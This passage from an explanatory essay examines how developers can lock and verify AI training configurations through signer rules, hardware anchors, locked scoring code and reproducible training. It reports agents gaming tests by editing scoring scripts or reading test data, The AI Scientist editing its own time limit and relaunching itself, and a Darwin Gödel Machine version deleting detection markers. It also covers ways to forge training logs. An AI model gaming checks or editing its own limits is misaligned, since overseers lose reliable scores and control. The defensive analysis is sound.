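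OWASP recommends that different people write, review and deploy changes to reward functions, human feedback data and system prompts. It also recommends that software compare the version in use with the approved one. With roles separated this way, the engineer in the example could propose a share of 0 per cent but could not approve it or start the run. The launcher has to enforce these roles, or somebody could bypass them, as happened with Grok's system prompt.

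### Anchoring the launcher in hardware

The launcher is itself software that an administrator could alter, so it helps if hardware checks it. A TPM can record the launcher's hash before it runs, and the storage server can release the key to the training data only if the hash is the expected one. An engineer who altered the launcher would then be unable to read the data. A tool called AICert already does something similar for fine-tuning. According to Vandendriessche and colleagues, it uses TPM measurements to tie the configuration and the hashes of the data to the resulting parameters.

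Training chips could provide another anchor. In *Part II*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) examine how hardware could back up promises about AI development. Secure boot and rollback protection can guard the firmware on these chips. One relatively simple option they describe is firmware that disables the chip unless the manufacturer or a regulator periodically renews its authorisation. In principle, each renewal could depend on evidence that the chip had been used for training only under approved manifests.

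The manufacturer would have to cooperate, because nobody else can sign the firmware. Outsiders would also find it hard to check what firmware on a proprietary chip does. An attacker with physical access might defeat the signature check with fault injection, such as a voltage glitch. An AI company that owns its data centre has that access, unlike an engineer working remotely. Hardware anchors therefore protect a company from intruders and most employees better than they protect the public from the company.

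Petrie and Aarne also discuss trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a processor. The hardware uses secret keys to sign a record of the software loaded there, which makes the record difficult to fake. A developer can use this record to prove that an approved run took place, but not to rule out an unapproved run on other machines with different software.

Purpose-built hardware could enforce more, but it would take years to arrive. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with built-in guarantees would displace older ones in frontier AI development 3.7 to 7.9 years after a manufacturer starts work on them. For the next few years, a developer who wants a hardware anchor will mostly have to use TPMs, protected processor areas and the firmware protections that chips already have.

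### How many people should approve

Requiring more signatures makes wrongful approval less likely but delays more runs. Suppose there are three signers, and each has a 0.02 probability of being compromised, whether by bribery, blackmail or a stolen key. If the launcher needs two signatures, wrongful approval requires either exactly two compromised signers or all three. If the signers are independent, the probability is

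3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³ = 0.001176 + 0.000008 ≈ 0.0012

This is about one seventeenth of the risk with a single signer. Requiring all three signatures reduces the risk to 0.000008, but then one absent signer can delay a run. The last column of the table assumes each signer is unavailable 5 per cent of the time.

| Rule | Probability of wrongful approval | Probability that a run has to wait |
|---|---|---|
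| One signer | 0.02 | 5% |
| Two of three | 0.0012 | 0.7% |
| Three of three | 0.000008 | 14% |

Requiring two of three signers is better than relying on a single signer on both counts, so it is a sensible starting point. But the low figure depends on the signers being independent, and colleagues at the same company often aren't. For example, an executive who can end all three signers' careers can pressure them all at once.

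Suppose there is a 0.01 probability that an executive does this successfully. The total risk becomes 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0012, or about 0.011, more than nine times the earlier figure. Requiring all three signatures barely helps, because the executive can obtain the third too. Ten signers who report to the same person would have the same problem.

Signers can also fail together without being pressured. If all three use the same software to view changes to the file, an attacker who alters that software can hide a change from all of them. Three honest signers can also make the same mistake, especially if each assumes the others have read the file carefully.

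An outside signer helps if their signature is mandatory. If the outsider is one of three signers under a two-of-three rule, the executive needs only the other two. But suppose the launcher requires signatures from two of the three employees and from the outsider, who has an independent 0.02 probability of being compromised. The risk then falls to about 0.011 × 0.02, or 0.0002. The drawback is that the company has to show its settings to someone it doesn't employ and let that person delay its runs.

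The rule for approving changes also needs protection. Petrie and Aarne want their hardware to accept an update only when enough of the parties named in advance have approved it, and they note that an update could change the rules for later updates. Someone who can replace the list of signers doesn't need to corrupt any of them. Changing the public keys or the required number of signatures should therefore require more approval than changing a step size.

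All this would be too slow for everyday research, where a team may start dozens of small experiments a day. Banerjee and Aarne warn that companies don't adopt many security measures of this kind because they reduce productivity too much. One compromise is to leave small experiments unlocked on separate machines and require a signed manifest for any run whose checkpoints might be released. The release program would then reject every checkpoint from the unlocked machines. Signers are also more likely to read the manifests if they have three to approve a week instead of thirty a day.

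### Correcting a mistaken objective

A developer could go further and imitate mask ROM by approving one safety configuration and then destroying the signing keys. Nobody could then steal the keys, and executives could not press the signers to approve a change. A permanent lock would also prevent a series of reasonable-looking approvals from gradually cutting the share of safety examples from 5 per cent to 4, then to 3 and eventually to zero.

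Locking a training configuration would make any mistake in it permanent. Mistakes in an objective are harder to find than mistakes in a boot ROM, because nobody can test behaviour guidelines against everything people will ask a model to do, whereas engineers can test whether a signature check rejects a false signature.

OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, shows how such guidelines change. On October 29, 2026, the company reorganised it around five values, the first of which is faithfulness to human intent. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models now take more consequential actions and need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the update also removed most of the style rules.

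Some rules had become unnecessary. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) mentions a rule that told earlier models to show their work before answering hard calculation problems. Newer models learned to do this in training. A permanent lock set in 2024, when the first version of the Model Spec appeared, would have kept such rules in force for models that no longer needed them.

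The same article describes a process that would fit a two-step lock. Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change, and a broad group from different parts of the company approves the final text. A lock would leave proposals open and require signatures only for the approved version. OpenAI wants the document to evolve "without turning into an unstable moving target", and a lock on guidelines should achieve the same thing.

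Locking the text of the guidelines isn't enough, because somebody could still change the examples or scoring code that put it into practice. OpenAI says its Model Spec sets out intended behaviour, not the details of how training produces it. The guidelines can also change without immediately affecting the model. In October, OpenAI said its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new version. A manifest should identify the exact version that a run used, because the one on the company's website may be newer.

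The revision also shows why signers need more than a pair of hashes. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new texts line by line. He found many passages moved or reworded, but judged the two versions similar in philosophy and practice. A hash changes completely whether somebody fixes a comma or deletes a safety rule, so signers have to read a comparison of the texts to see what changed.

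The case for allowing deliberate change is stronger than the case for a permanent lock. A wrong objective that nobody can correct will affect every model trained with it, whereas good approval rules can reduce the risk of a harmful change. The developer can still make a few limits harder to change. For instance, the launcher could refuse any manifest with less than 3 per cent safety examples unless all the signers and an outsider approve. That would stop a series of small reductions at a known point, but such limits only work for dangers that somebody anticipated.

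To make an ordinary change, somebody would propose a new file and train a small model with it to look for side effects. The signers would read the comparison and the test results, then sign manifest 8, which would contain the hash of manifest 7. From then on, the launcher would reject manifest 7 for any model that might be released. Researchers could still repeat an old run on the unlocked machines if they needed to investigate a fault.

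If the change comes in the middle of a run, the launcher stops it at a signed checkpoint and resumes from there under the new manifest. The log then records which steps used which configuration.

### Emergency changes

Most emergencies don't require a quick change to training. If a released model starts giving dangerous answers, changing its training may take weeks or months, according to Google. In the meantime, developers can filter the model's inputs and outputs, for example by returning a standard message to a problematic type of request. These filters are deployment settings, so adding them doesn't involve the launcher.

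Restarting after a hardware failure shouldn't need approval either, as long as the run resumes from its latest signed checkpoint under the same manifest. Large runs can fail several times a day, which is too often for any group of signers to approve each restart.

Stopping a run should be easier than starting one. If any signer can stop it alone, a signer who notices a fault at night doesn't have to wake anyone else. Tian admitted to stopping a colleague's jobs, so a signer could abuse this power, but the log would record who had used it.

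A fault discovered in the middle of an important run is harder to handle. Suppose a team finds that its scoring code rewards answers that help people make weapons, but it can't reach two of the three signers. The team can stop the run at once. Waiting until morning to correct the code leaves expensive chips idle, but it rarely endangers the public, because the model hasn't been released. The argument for an emergency exception is therefore mainly financial.

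A company that wants an emergency override anyway could let one signer and a security officer approve a short list of changes for 24 hours. The launcher would quarantine every resulting checkpoint until the usual signers approved the change. Without the quarantine, an attacker could get around the usual signers by inventing an emergency. Repair routes are a common weak point, and some exploits use the iPhone's repair mode.

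If a signing key is stolen, the company has to remove it from the launcher. That doesn't repair the models the attack has already affected, so the company also has to search the log for every run that depended on the key. Google recommends keeping records of each model's origins partly so that a developer can tell which models an attack affected.

If one of three keys is stolen, the other two signers can approve a replacement under the two-of-three rule. If two are stolen, the thief can also approve a replacement, because the launcher can't distinguish the thief's signatures from those of the real signers. The company then needs a recovery key that it has kept offline and a launcher built from the start to let that key override the others.

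## Does the lock hold when AI agents run the training?

An AI agent could cut the share of safety examples to zero, as the engineer did in the earlier example. An agent is a model that works through a task with tools, such as a text editor and a command line, and checks the results as it goes. Agents that edit training code need permission to write files, and they are often told to raise a score. If those files include the code that calculates the score, changing that code may be the easiest way to raise the score. An agent can do this without hidden goals.

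### How much of the work agents do

In January 2026, OpenAI's researchers used coding agents mainly to write research and infrastructure code. By August, they also used agents much more for technical help and for monitoring runs, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026). By then, the research organisation's agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour. On July 20, OpenAI temporarily shut down the container service it used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure.

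In November the company published a follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), which estimates the share of delegated tasks that agents complete without anyone stepping in. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), that share rose between March and October from 23 to 46 per cent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent for tasks of four to eight hours. Part of the rise may come from researchers choosing more suitable tasks to delegate. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents succeeded on 79 per cent of those checks but had a 75 per cent failure rate on complex code for running finished models.

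An agent assigned to watch a training run can easily end up repairing it. The Rundown AI mentions a case from Anthropic in which Claude diagnosed a broken pipeline, repaired and tested it, and asked an engineer whether to deploy the fix. The engineer's approval protects the pipeline only if the agent can't deploy the fix without it.

### An experiment with four levels of locking

*RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) tested what happens when agents can edit the code that grades them. In each trial, an agent got a fresh folder with a training script, a scoring script and data. The agent proposed edits, and the test software applied them, trained a model and scored it on examples reserved for testing. The software also logged which files the scripts opened. The three tasks were predicting credit risk from tables, classifying small images, and judging whether a sentence is positive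 or negative.

An agent can get a false score by tampering with the scoring script or by letting the training script read the test data, which Atinafu and Cohen call leakage. Suppose a model classifies 820 of 1,000 test images correctly. The agent could edit the scoring script to print 0.99 without changing the model. It could also train the model on the test answers, and the model might then classify 990 of those images correctly, but only because it had memorised the answers.

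Atinafu and Cohen blocked each route separately, then both together. They tested a scripted attacker that always tried both routes, a control that made no edits, and two ordinary agents whose prompt asked for a better score and didn't mention cheating. They ran the full set of trials on each of two small language models, TinyLlama with 1.1 billion parameters and a Qwen model with 7 billion. For each model and each level of locking, they ran 120 trials with the attacker, 120 with the control and 240 with the ordinary agents. The total was 3,840 trials.

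| What is locked | Scripted tampering succeeds | Scripted leakage succeeds | Ordinary agents get a false score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Scoring | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Test data, during training | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Both | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The scripted attacks show that neither lock can replace the other. A developer who protects only the scoring code can still get a worthless score from a model that has seen the answers. With both locks on, the attacks failed in all 240 trials. The script only repeated the same attacks, so this result doesn't show whether the locks would stop an attacker that searches for new ones.

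The control trials, which tested for false alarms, produced none. However, in 11 of the 240 control trials with nothing locked, the reported score differed from the reference score even though the agent had changed nothing. Atinafu and Cohen labelled these cases inconclusive. A developer who treats every mismatch as sabotage would accuse some innocent agents, so it is better to also check for an altered file or a forbidden read.

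### Where the 50 per cent comes from

The ordinary agents tried to change the scoring in half their trials, and the log recorded no attempts to read the test data during training. Atinafu and Cohen counted any proposed edit to the scoring script as an attempt, so a small model that misunderstood the task and edited the wrong file would count too. But many of the edits were not harmless mistakes, since the reported scores tended to be well above the true ones where the edits took effect.

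The figure also combines two agents with 120 trials each. The combined rate would be exactly 50 per cent if one agent edited the scoring script every time and the other never did, or if each edited it half the time. Atinafu and Cohen don't report the agents separately, so readers can't tell which happened. The rate is the same for both language models, although one is more than six times the size of the other. This makes the first explanation plausible, in which case the figure reflects how one agent was built more than how often models tamper.

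The lock has the same effect under either explanation, because an outside copy of the scoring code gives the true score whether one agent tampers every time or both tamper half the time.

### Harmless edits instead of blocked ones

Locking the scoring did not stop agents from editing the script in their folder. The test software detected that the script's hash had changed and took the score from an untouched copy outside the folder instead. Successful tampering fell to zero by design, because the software always replaced the reported score with the trusted one.

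The PC locks described earlier are meant to prevent the write. Here the write succeeds, but it changes a file that nobody relies on, so the agent has no race condition to exploit. The edit also stays in the folder as evidence, which helps a developer decide whether to trust the agent with other work.

When the scoring code also produces the rewards used in training, the trusted outside copy of that code has to calculate those rewards during the run as well as the final score. A correct final score alone may reveal that an agent edited the rewards, but only after the model has learned from them.

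### What locking costs

With ordinary agents, locking the scoring increased the median running time by 25 to 31 per cent, while blocking access to the test data alone added only a few per cent. In the control trials, both locks together added about 2 per cent. Atinafu and Cohen say the difference arises because ordinary agents trigger more rounds of scoring, and each round needs extra checks and a trusted calculation.

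The percentage probably doesn't apply to large training runs. These were small jobs on a single graphics card, and the overhead depends on how often an agent asks for a score. A run that scores a checkpoint every few hours would spend a much smaller share of its time on it.

### Weak points in the experiment

The locks operated at the file level, and Atinafu and Cohen did not test attacks on the operating system or poisoned training examples. Their software watched file access from inside the process that ran the trial. They acknowledge that it could miss files opened by a separate program, so the count of zero leakage attempts may be too low. A capable agent might also get around the block on test data by opening the files from a separate program, so a real lock needs the operating system or a separate machine to enforce it.

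Both language models were also far weaker than the agents that AI companies use. Stronger models do cheat in similar tasks. *BAITBENCH* (2026) describes three machine-learning tasks with planted shortcuts. Seven agents based on larger models, including versions of Claude, Gemini and GPT, took illegitimate shortcuts in 57 per cent of runs. The rates ranged from 21 per cent for a Kimi model to 76 per cent for a Claude model. Adding a rule about validation to the prompt made little difference overall (54 per cent, against 60 without it), although GPT-5.4's rate fell from 62 to 38. Two language models judged the runs, and one of them, GPT-5.4, was also one of the models tested. The rates show how often agents take shortcuts planted for them, but give little indication of how common such shortcuts are in real training systems.

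A launcher that compares hashes and then leaves the files writable would not catch an agent that changes them after training starts. *BenchShield* (2026) reports reward hacking, which means raising a score without doing the intended work, in 314 of 456 recorded agent runs. The agents typically did legitimate work first and cheated partway through, so neither a scan at the start nor a check of the final answer would catch it.

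In one of the benchmarks that *BenchShield* covers, almost all the cheating consisted of looking at protected information. Read-only storage doesn't prevent that. If an agent could benefit from knowing the test answers, the developer has to keep them on a system the agent can't read.

### Research agents that changed their own limits

Some research systems have edited their own restrictions without anyone planting a shortcut. *The AI Scientist* (2024) describes an early system that used language models to propose ideas in machine learning, write and run the experiments, and draft papers. When its experiments ran over the time limit, it sometimes tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. In one run it wrote code that kept relaunching itself, and a person had to intervene. In another it saved a checkpoint after every update, and the checkpoints took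 up nearly a terabyte of storage.

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) reproduces the edits to the time limit and the relaunching code. The system could change the code that contained the limit, so the limit did not reliably restrict it. The 2024 paper recommends running the system in a container with limited storage and internet access. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026), a later paper on The AI Scientist, still describes the system's direct sandboxing as minimal.

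The same freedom to edit code also helped. The researchers had forgotten to create a folder for the results of one set of experiments, and in every successful run that produced a paper, the AI noticed and fixed the error. A lock on the whole project would have prevented these repairs. It makes more sense to lock the time limit and the scoring code, and leave the experiment code editable.

### A checker that relied on editable code

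Even a scorer that an agent cannot access can give a false result if the agent controls its input. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which coding agents rewrite their own software while the language model inside them stays fixed. The system tests each new version, archives the ones that work, and picks versions from the archive to modify further.

In a side experiment, the researchers tried to correct a fault in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With very long inputs, the model sometimes made up a tool's results without using the tool. To detect this, the researchers had the agent's software add special markers whenever the agent actually used a tool. If those markers appeared in the model's own text, the model had imitated a tool call, and that version of the agent lost points.

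One version reached the perfect score of 2.0 after only two modifications. It had removed the code that added the markers, despite instructions not to change the markers. The checker then found no imitated markers, but the model still invented results. Another version scored 1.67 by actually reducing the problem, so a developer who picked the highest score would have chosen the wrong version.

Zhang and colleagues hid the checking code from the agents, and found that this kind of cheating was more frequent when the code was visible. Hiding it could not prevent the cheating, because the checker depended on markers produced by software the agent could edit. A manifest that locks the scoring code therefore also has to lock the code that records what the scorer reads.

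Agents could not change how the system maintained its archive or chose versions to modify. Zhang and colleagues fixed these processes to save computing power and would like to let agents improve them too. But they also suggest exploring an unmodifiable part that could evaluate the rest of the system and halt it, which is close to what a launcher does.

### Keeping the scorer out of reach

Newer systems combine several of these protections. *Frontier-Eng* (2026), a set of 47 engineering tasks for agents, makes the scoring code and reference data read-only. It also takes each score from the scoring program's output rather than from any file the agent writes, so an agent can't raise its score by writing a false result to a file.

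*Infinity Machine* (2026) describes a research agent that modifies its own software but can't reach the fixed core that grades it. The core runs the scorer in a separate container, and the agent's container has no copy of the scorer or the hidden test data. Before grading, the system rejects any proposed modification that changes even one byte of the core's files.

The system also holds any modification that improves the score by a suspiciously large amount until someone reviews it. That rule might have caught the perfect score in the Darwin Gödel Machine, but it wouldn't catch an agent that cheats for small gains.

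The agent may propose new scoring code, which normally has no effect until a person approves it. In autonomous mode, the system approves the code after testing it on known cases, searching for ways to cheat it and independently rechecking the final result. This avoids waiting for a person, but if all three checks miss a way to cheat, the code can take effect with that flaw.

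## Can anyone check that the locked configuration produced the model?

The launcher's signed notes connect each checkpoint to a manifest, but the launcher doesn't compute the parameters. Someone who doubts the notes would want to repeat the training and compare the results. That kind of check works well for ordinary software.

### Reproducible builds

Compiling a program turns its source code into a file that a processor can run. A build is reproducible if the same source code and tools always produce the same bytes. If a customer suspects that somebody has tampered with a company's build machine, they can compile the published source with the same tools on a clean machine and compare the resulting file's hash with that of the company's file. A mismatch means something went wrong. If the hashes match, the company's file came from that source, and the customer doesn't have to trust the company's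 signature or machines.

Builds of the same source code used to differ because compilers often wrote the build time into the output file or took the source files in whatever order the disk listed them. Developers had to remove these differences one by one.

Anyone can also reproduce the one-parameter model described earlier by starting at w = 1 and repeating the two steps to get 2.28. But a large training run usually gives different parameters each time, even if every file on the manifest is the same.

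### Why the same run gives different parameters

Computers round. A 32-bit floating-point number, a common format in training, keeps 24 binary digits of precision. The number 100,000,001 needs 27, so the computer stores the nearest value it can, which is 100,000,000. The order of a sum therefore matters:

(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0

(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1

Training consists largely of long sums, and a graphics processor divides each one among many parallel units. Some programs add each unit's partial sum as soon as it arrives, so the order of addition depends on timing. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a report on a large Chinese language model, names such additions as a common cause of differences between runs, mainly in the part of each training step that calculates the slopes. *DASH* (2026) repeated one such calculation ten times and found deviations of roughly 0.0001.

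The next step starts from slightly different parameters and gets slightly different slopes, so the gap can grow. According to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026), two runs of the same configuration that differ only in such small effects produce meaningfully different models.

Fixing the seed in the manifest doesn't prevent this, because the seed determines the random choices and not the order of additions. AMD's *Determinism and reproducibility* therefore treats seeded training and bit-for-bit repeatable training as separate goals. Even bit-for-bit repeatability may hold on only one kind of machine. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) lists several reasons why the same program gives different bits on different hardware. One chip calculates a × b + c in a single operation and rounds once, while another multiplies, rounds, adds and rounds again. Apple's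 graphics processors turn numbers very close to zero into exactly zero, whereas NVIDIA's keep them by default. Different makers' random-number generators also produce different sequences from the same seed.

The number of processors also matters, because it determines where the software splits each sum. In *CertiSum*, Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on two processors and then on four, with everything else the same. Repeating the run on two processors gave results that were identical bit for bit, but using four gave different results. Even before any training, the change in processor count altered 18 times as many of the model's predictions in a 4-bit number format that makes training cheaper as in a common 16-bit one.

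### What a signed record proves

A valid checkpoint note identifies the file that the launcher saw, but not how the training machines produced it.

Suppose the engineer from the earlier example gains control of a training machine. The approved run starts normally, with 5 per cent safety examples. Before the launcher hashes the last checkpoint, the engineer replaces it with one from a private run that had no safety examples. The launcher then signs a note that links the replacement's parameters to the approved manifest. If an investigator repeats the approved run and gets a different hash, that isn't evidence of tampering, because repeating an honest run would probably give a different hash too. For the same reason, an honest developer can't use a repeat run to show that it didn't tamper.

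Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) argue in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* that signed records of this kind only shift the problem to whether the party attesting to the training process can be trusted. Anyone can check a reproducible build by recreating the file, but a verifier of a trained model has to rely on that party. An attacker who controls it, or the training environment it vouches for, can produce valid records for a poisoned model. In a similar attack in early 2026, attackers compromised the automated build system of LiteLLM, a widely used AI software library, and used it to publish a release that stole passwords and keys. The usual signature checks did not detect the attack because the release came from the legitimate system.

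The AIBoMGen platform reduces this risk by keeping engineers off its machines, but readers of its records still have to trust the platform.

Cesarano and Monperrus propose using attestation only for the training itself and checking the other steps by repeating them. Filtering the data, converting text into numbers and compressing the finished model usually give the same output every time, so a second party can rerun them and compare hashes. In the example, an auditor could confirm that the prepared dataset contains 10,000 safety examples and that the compressed model on sale came from the signed checkpoint. The auditor would still have to trust somebody's claim that the training used that dataset.

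This is worth doing because it takes little effort and leaves an attacker fewer places to interfere. But what remains is larger than Cesarano and Monperrus suggest, because it includes all of the training.

### Re-running part of the log

Proof-of-learning, which Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021, is meant to check the training itself. The developer saves checkpoints at regular intervals, along with a list of the examples used between them. A verifier picks a segment, loads the checkpoint at its start, repeats the training steps and compares the result with the next saved checkpoint. Checking a few segments takes much less computation than repeating the whole run.

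Rounding makes honest repetitions differ slightly, so the verifier has to set a tolerance. The tolerance must be larger than those differences and much smaller than the distance between two independently trained models. If honest repetitions differ by up to 0.001 and independent models by about 1, the verifier might accept any difference below 0.01.

Jia and colleagues had argued from experiments that forging a log would take at least as much work as training honestly. Within months, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021) reported forgeries that took less work in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*. Jia, who had led the original proposal, then joined Fang and colleagues on *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022). They found that a stricter verifier could easily stop those forgeries, but then produced new ones that took even less work and succeeded under many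 different settings.

Much of the weakness comes from the tolerance. Nobody has a precise model of how rounding errors spread through training, which would be needed to set a limit that accepts all honest segments and no forged ones. Fang and colleagues conclude that a provably secure version won't be possible until training is better understood. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still listed a version that resists forgery as future research.

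Proof-of-learning was partly meant to expose thieves who claim a stolen model as their own. A dishonest developer can fake a training log more easily than a thief can, because it also has the original data, the machines and all the intermediate checkpoints. A log that passes the check is some evidence of an honest run, but a developer with a strong motive to cheat could probably fake one.

### How many segments to check

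Even a perfect comparison only covers the segments that the verifier picks. Suppose a run has 1,000 segments, the developer altered ten of them, and the verifier checks 100 at random. The probability that the verifier misses all ten is

900/1000 × 899/999 × … × 891/991 ≈ 0.35

so the check catches the tampering with a probability of about 65 per cent. If the developer altered only one segment, the probability is 100/1000, or 10 per cent.

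| Altered segments out of 1,000 | Caught by checking 100 | Caught by checking 300 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 30% |
| 10 | 65% | 97% |
| 50 | more than 99% | almost 100% |

Sampling works well for detecting changes that affect a whole stage. If safety training takes up 50 segments and someone removes the safety examples, all 50 change, and a check of 100 segments will almost certainly include at least one of them.

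Checking only a sample of training segments works badly against a small, precise change. In the experiment mentioned earlier, 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, according to Banerjee and Aarne. Donaghy and colleagues trained a model on documents that averaged 1,356 tokens, or fragments of text, and most training steps used 4.7 million tokens. At that size, 250 average documents would take up about 7 per cent of a single step. A backdoor planted in one early step might fade as training continues, so an attacker has more reason to target late segments. Checking all of the last segments and sampling the rest would be sensible.

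The developer also mustn't know in advance which segments the verifier will choose. The original scheme checked the segments with the largest parameter changes, and Fang and colleagues showed that an adversary could use that rule to influence which segments were checked. The verifier can avoid this by choosing segments at random after the developer has committed to the whole log.

### SciCheck

*SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) combines sampling with a statistical test. The model's trainer first posts a blueprint that fixes the data, the model's structure, the settings and the procedure. A verifier trains a separate reference model from the same blueprint. A program called the judge learns what the slopes look like during the reference run and checks whether those in the submitted run look similar. The verifier also re-runs ten randomly chosen 50-step segments. The trainer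 must publish a hash covering the checkpoints from each epoch (one pass through the data), which stops them from changing the checkpoints later.

Nguyen and colleagues tested SciCheck on three kinds of small model with three forms of cheating. Some runs reversed the sign of part of the gradient, some used wrong labels, and some skipped the last part of training and filled the record with copied statistics. SciCheck rejected every run with reversed gradients or wrong labels. It rejected no honest runs for two of the model types and 4.4 per cent for the third.

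Skipped training was harder to catch. When the trainer had skipped 10 per cent of the run, SciCheck accepted 31 to 47 per cent of the fakes, depending on the type of model. At 30 per cent it accepted 2 to 4 per cent, and at 50 per cent none. These results are close to the rates expected from sampling. If a share s of the segments is fake and the verifier draws k of them, the probability of catching the fake is at least 1 − (1 − s)ᵏ, which is 65 per cent for s = 0.1 and k = 10. Drawing 29 segments raises it to 95 per cent.

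The judge added almost nothing to these results. It could recognise reversed slopes if there were enough of them, but every statistical detector tested rated the copied statistics about as normal as an honest run's. Re-running segments alone did as well as the full system on two model types and slightly better on the third. Yet the judge needs the reference run, which is the main reason verification took 1.5 to 2.3 times as long as training the model again. Re-running the ten segments took less than 1.5 seconds. The verifier also used the reference run to set the tolerance, so dropping the judge would not save all the time spent on that run.

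The tolerance was a problem here too. On the image classifier it ranged from 0.05 to 0.84, where 1 means the saved result is off by the segment's entire movement. One fake passed because the only suspicious segment in the sample was 70 per cent genuine, and its error of 0.58 was below that verifier's limit of 0.65.

The largest model Nguyen and colleagues tested had about 500,000 parameters, a tiny fraction of a language model's. They did not test forgers who design their logs to pass a re-run. They put the chance of detecting a single altered segment at 1.5 to 12 per cent. They also noticed that a trainer could submit segments from one run and the finished model from another, because the protocol doesn't require each segment to start where the previous one ended. The chained checkpoint notes in the launcher design would make it easy to check that each segment does.

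### Proving the calculation with cryptography

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a calculation was correct without revealing the private data that went into it. The verifier checks the proof instead of repeating the calculation or choosing samples. If the proof is valid, every step followed the stated rules, with a negligible chance of error.

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) applies this to training adapters. The proof covers the starting model, the settings, a fingerprint of the dataset and every update to the adapter. It can also enforce limits on how many examples come from each category, even if the examples are secret. A developer could prove that at least 5 per cent were safety examples by capping all other examples at a combined 95 per cent.

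Checking the final proof takes less than 200 milliseconds, and the file is only 4 to 6 megabytes. Producing the proof takes much longer, at 16.8 to 31.2 seconds for each training step, depending on the size of the adapter. Training on 200,000 examples in batches of 64 takes 3,125 steps, so proving them one after another would take about 15 to 27 hours, which a company could accept for an important release.

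Ordinary floating-point arithmetic is awkward to prove, so the system uses numbers with a fixed count of digits and approximates some functions. This made the model 2 to 3 per cent worse at predicting text on the usual measure. The proof applies to the approximate calculation, so the developer has to release the adapter that calculation produced.

The computation required grows with the number of parameters being trained and the length of the texts. This rules out using the method, at least in its present form, to check the training of a large language model from scratch. It is better suited to the later safety stages, but the proof takes the starting model as given, so it would not detect a backdoor from pre-training.

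### Making training repeatable

All the trouble with tolerances comes from rounding, which engineers can control. Cesarano and Monperrus wrote in April 2026 that comparing outputs was "ruled out" for trained models. Two months later, *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* called bit-exact reproducibility of large models a "tractable engineering problem". Later evidence favours the second view.

Donaghy and colleagues at Gensyn trained a language model with 1.6 billion parameters so that anybody can replay its steps and get the same bits. Their software adds numbers in one fixed order and rounds a × b + c the same way on all hardware. It calculates each random number directly from the seed and the number's position, and it keeps the training text in the same order regardless of how many processors share the work. The run took 80,957 steps on 48 NVIDIA processors. It stopped and restarted several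 times, and the team compared the hashes of the repeated steps to confirm that each restart was correct.

The release includes the data, the code, a checkpoint for every 100 steps and a hash for each step. An auditor can replay a step on an ordinary graphics card, an Apple computer or even a normal processor. The hash must match exactly, so a forger can't hide a change within a margin of error. Changing one document would almost certainly change the hash.

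At the speed the team measured, replaying the full run on a single processor of the type they used would take about 15 minutes per step and more than two years in total. That is too much for one person, so the team wants many volunteers to check individual steps. Somebody should assign the steps, because if volunteers choose at random, covering all of them takes nearly a million replays on average. Volunteers also need to trust Gensyn's proprietary library of mathematical operations.

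Training this way costs about five times as much as with well-optimised ordinary software. Part of the extra cost comes from hashing, which takes around 6 of the 28 seconds in a typical step. The team expects to eliminate nearly all of that time by hashing on the graphics processors.

Rhyner and colleagues found a method for the 4-bit format, CertiSum, that needs less computation. The order of addition only matters when a sum needs more digits than the computer keeps. In 32-bit arithmetic, 1,000,000 + 1 − 1,000,000 gives 1 in any order, because every intermediate result fits into 24 binary digits. The same was true of 99.2 per cent of the matrix multiplication results in their test. CertiSum quickly checks whether a result meets this condition, keeps it if so, and otherwise calculates it exactly. For some operations that rarely pass, it skips the check and calculates the result exactly.

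| Project | Same bits with a different number of processors? | Same bits on another maker's hardware? | Extra cost | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | Not reported | Not reported | "Minimal", according to its developers | A leading large language model |
| CertiSum | Yes | Yes, AMD and NVIDIA | 12 to 61% more time per step, and up to 77% for small inputs | 200 steps of an 8-billion-parameter model |
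| OPEN-1B | Yes | Yes, including Apple and ordinary processors | About 5 times | A complete run with 1.6 billion parameters |

Companies have their own reasons to want repeatable training. *DeepSeek-V4* mentions debugging and finding the cause of sudden jumps in the error. *OpGuard*, by Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, compares runs bit by bit to find faults in large training jobs when overall measures, such as the average error, are too noisy to locate them. If two runs should match exactly, the first operation that differs shows where to look. Several of the researchers work at ByteDance, where this method might have shortened the search that Tian Keyu's former colleagues describe.

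The extra computing is therefore less of an obstacle than one would expect from the fivefold figure. A developer could also make only the safety stages repeatable. If those stages take up 2 per cent of the computing, using five times as much for them adds 8 per cent to the total. Auditors would then have to accept weaker evidence for the checkpoint where those stages begin.

Secrecy is a harder problem, because anyone who replays a step needs its data and the parameters at that point, and most AI companies publish neither. A company could let outside auditors replay steps on its premises, using machines the auditors control. The public would have to trust those auditors, but several competing organisations could replay the same steps, and any auditor who falsely reported a match would risk being exposed by the others.

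## Can the safety-relevant parameters be locked too?

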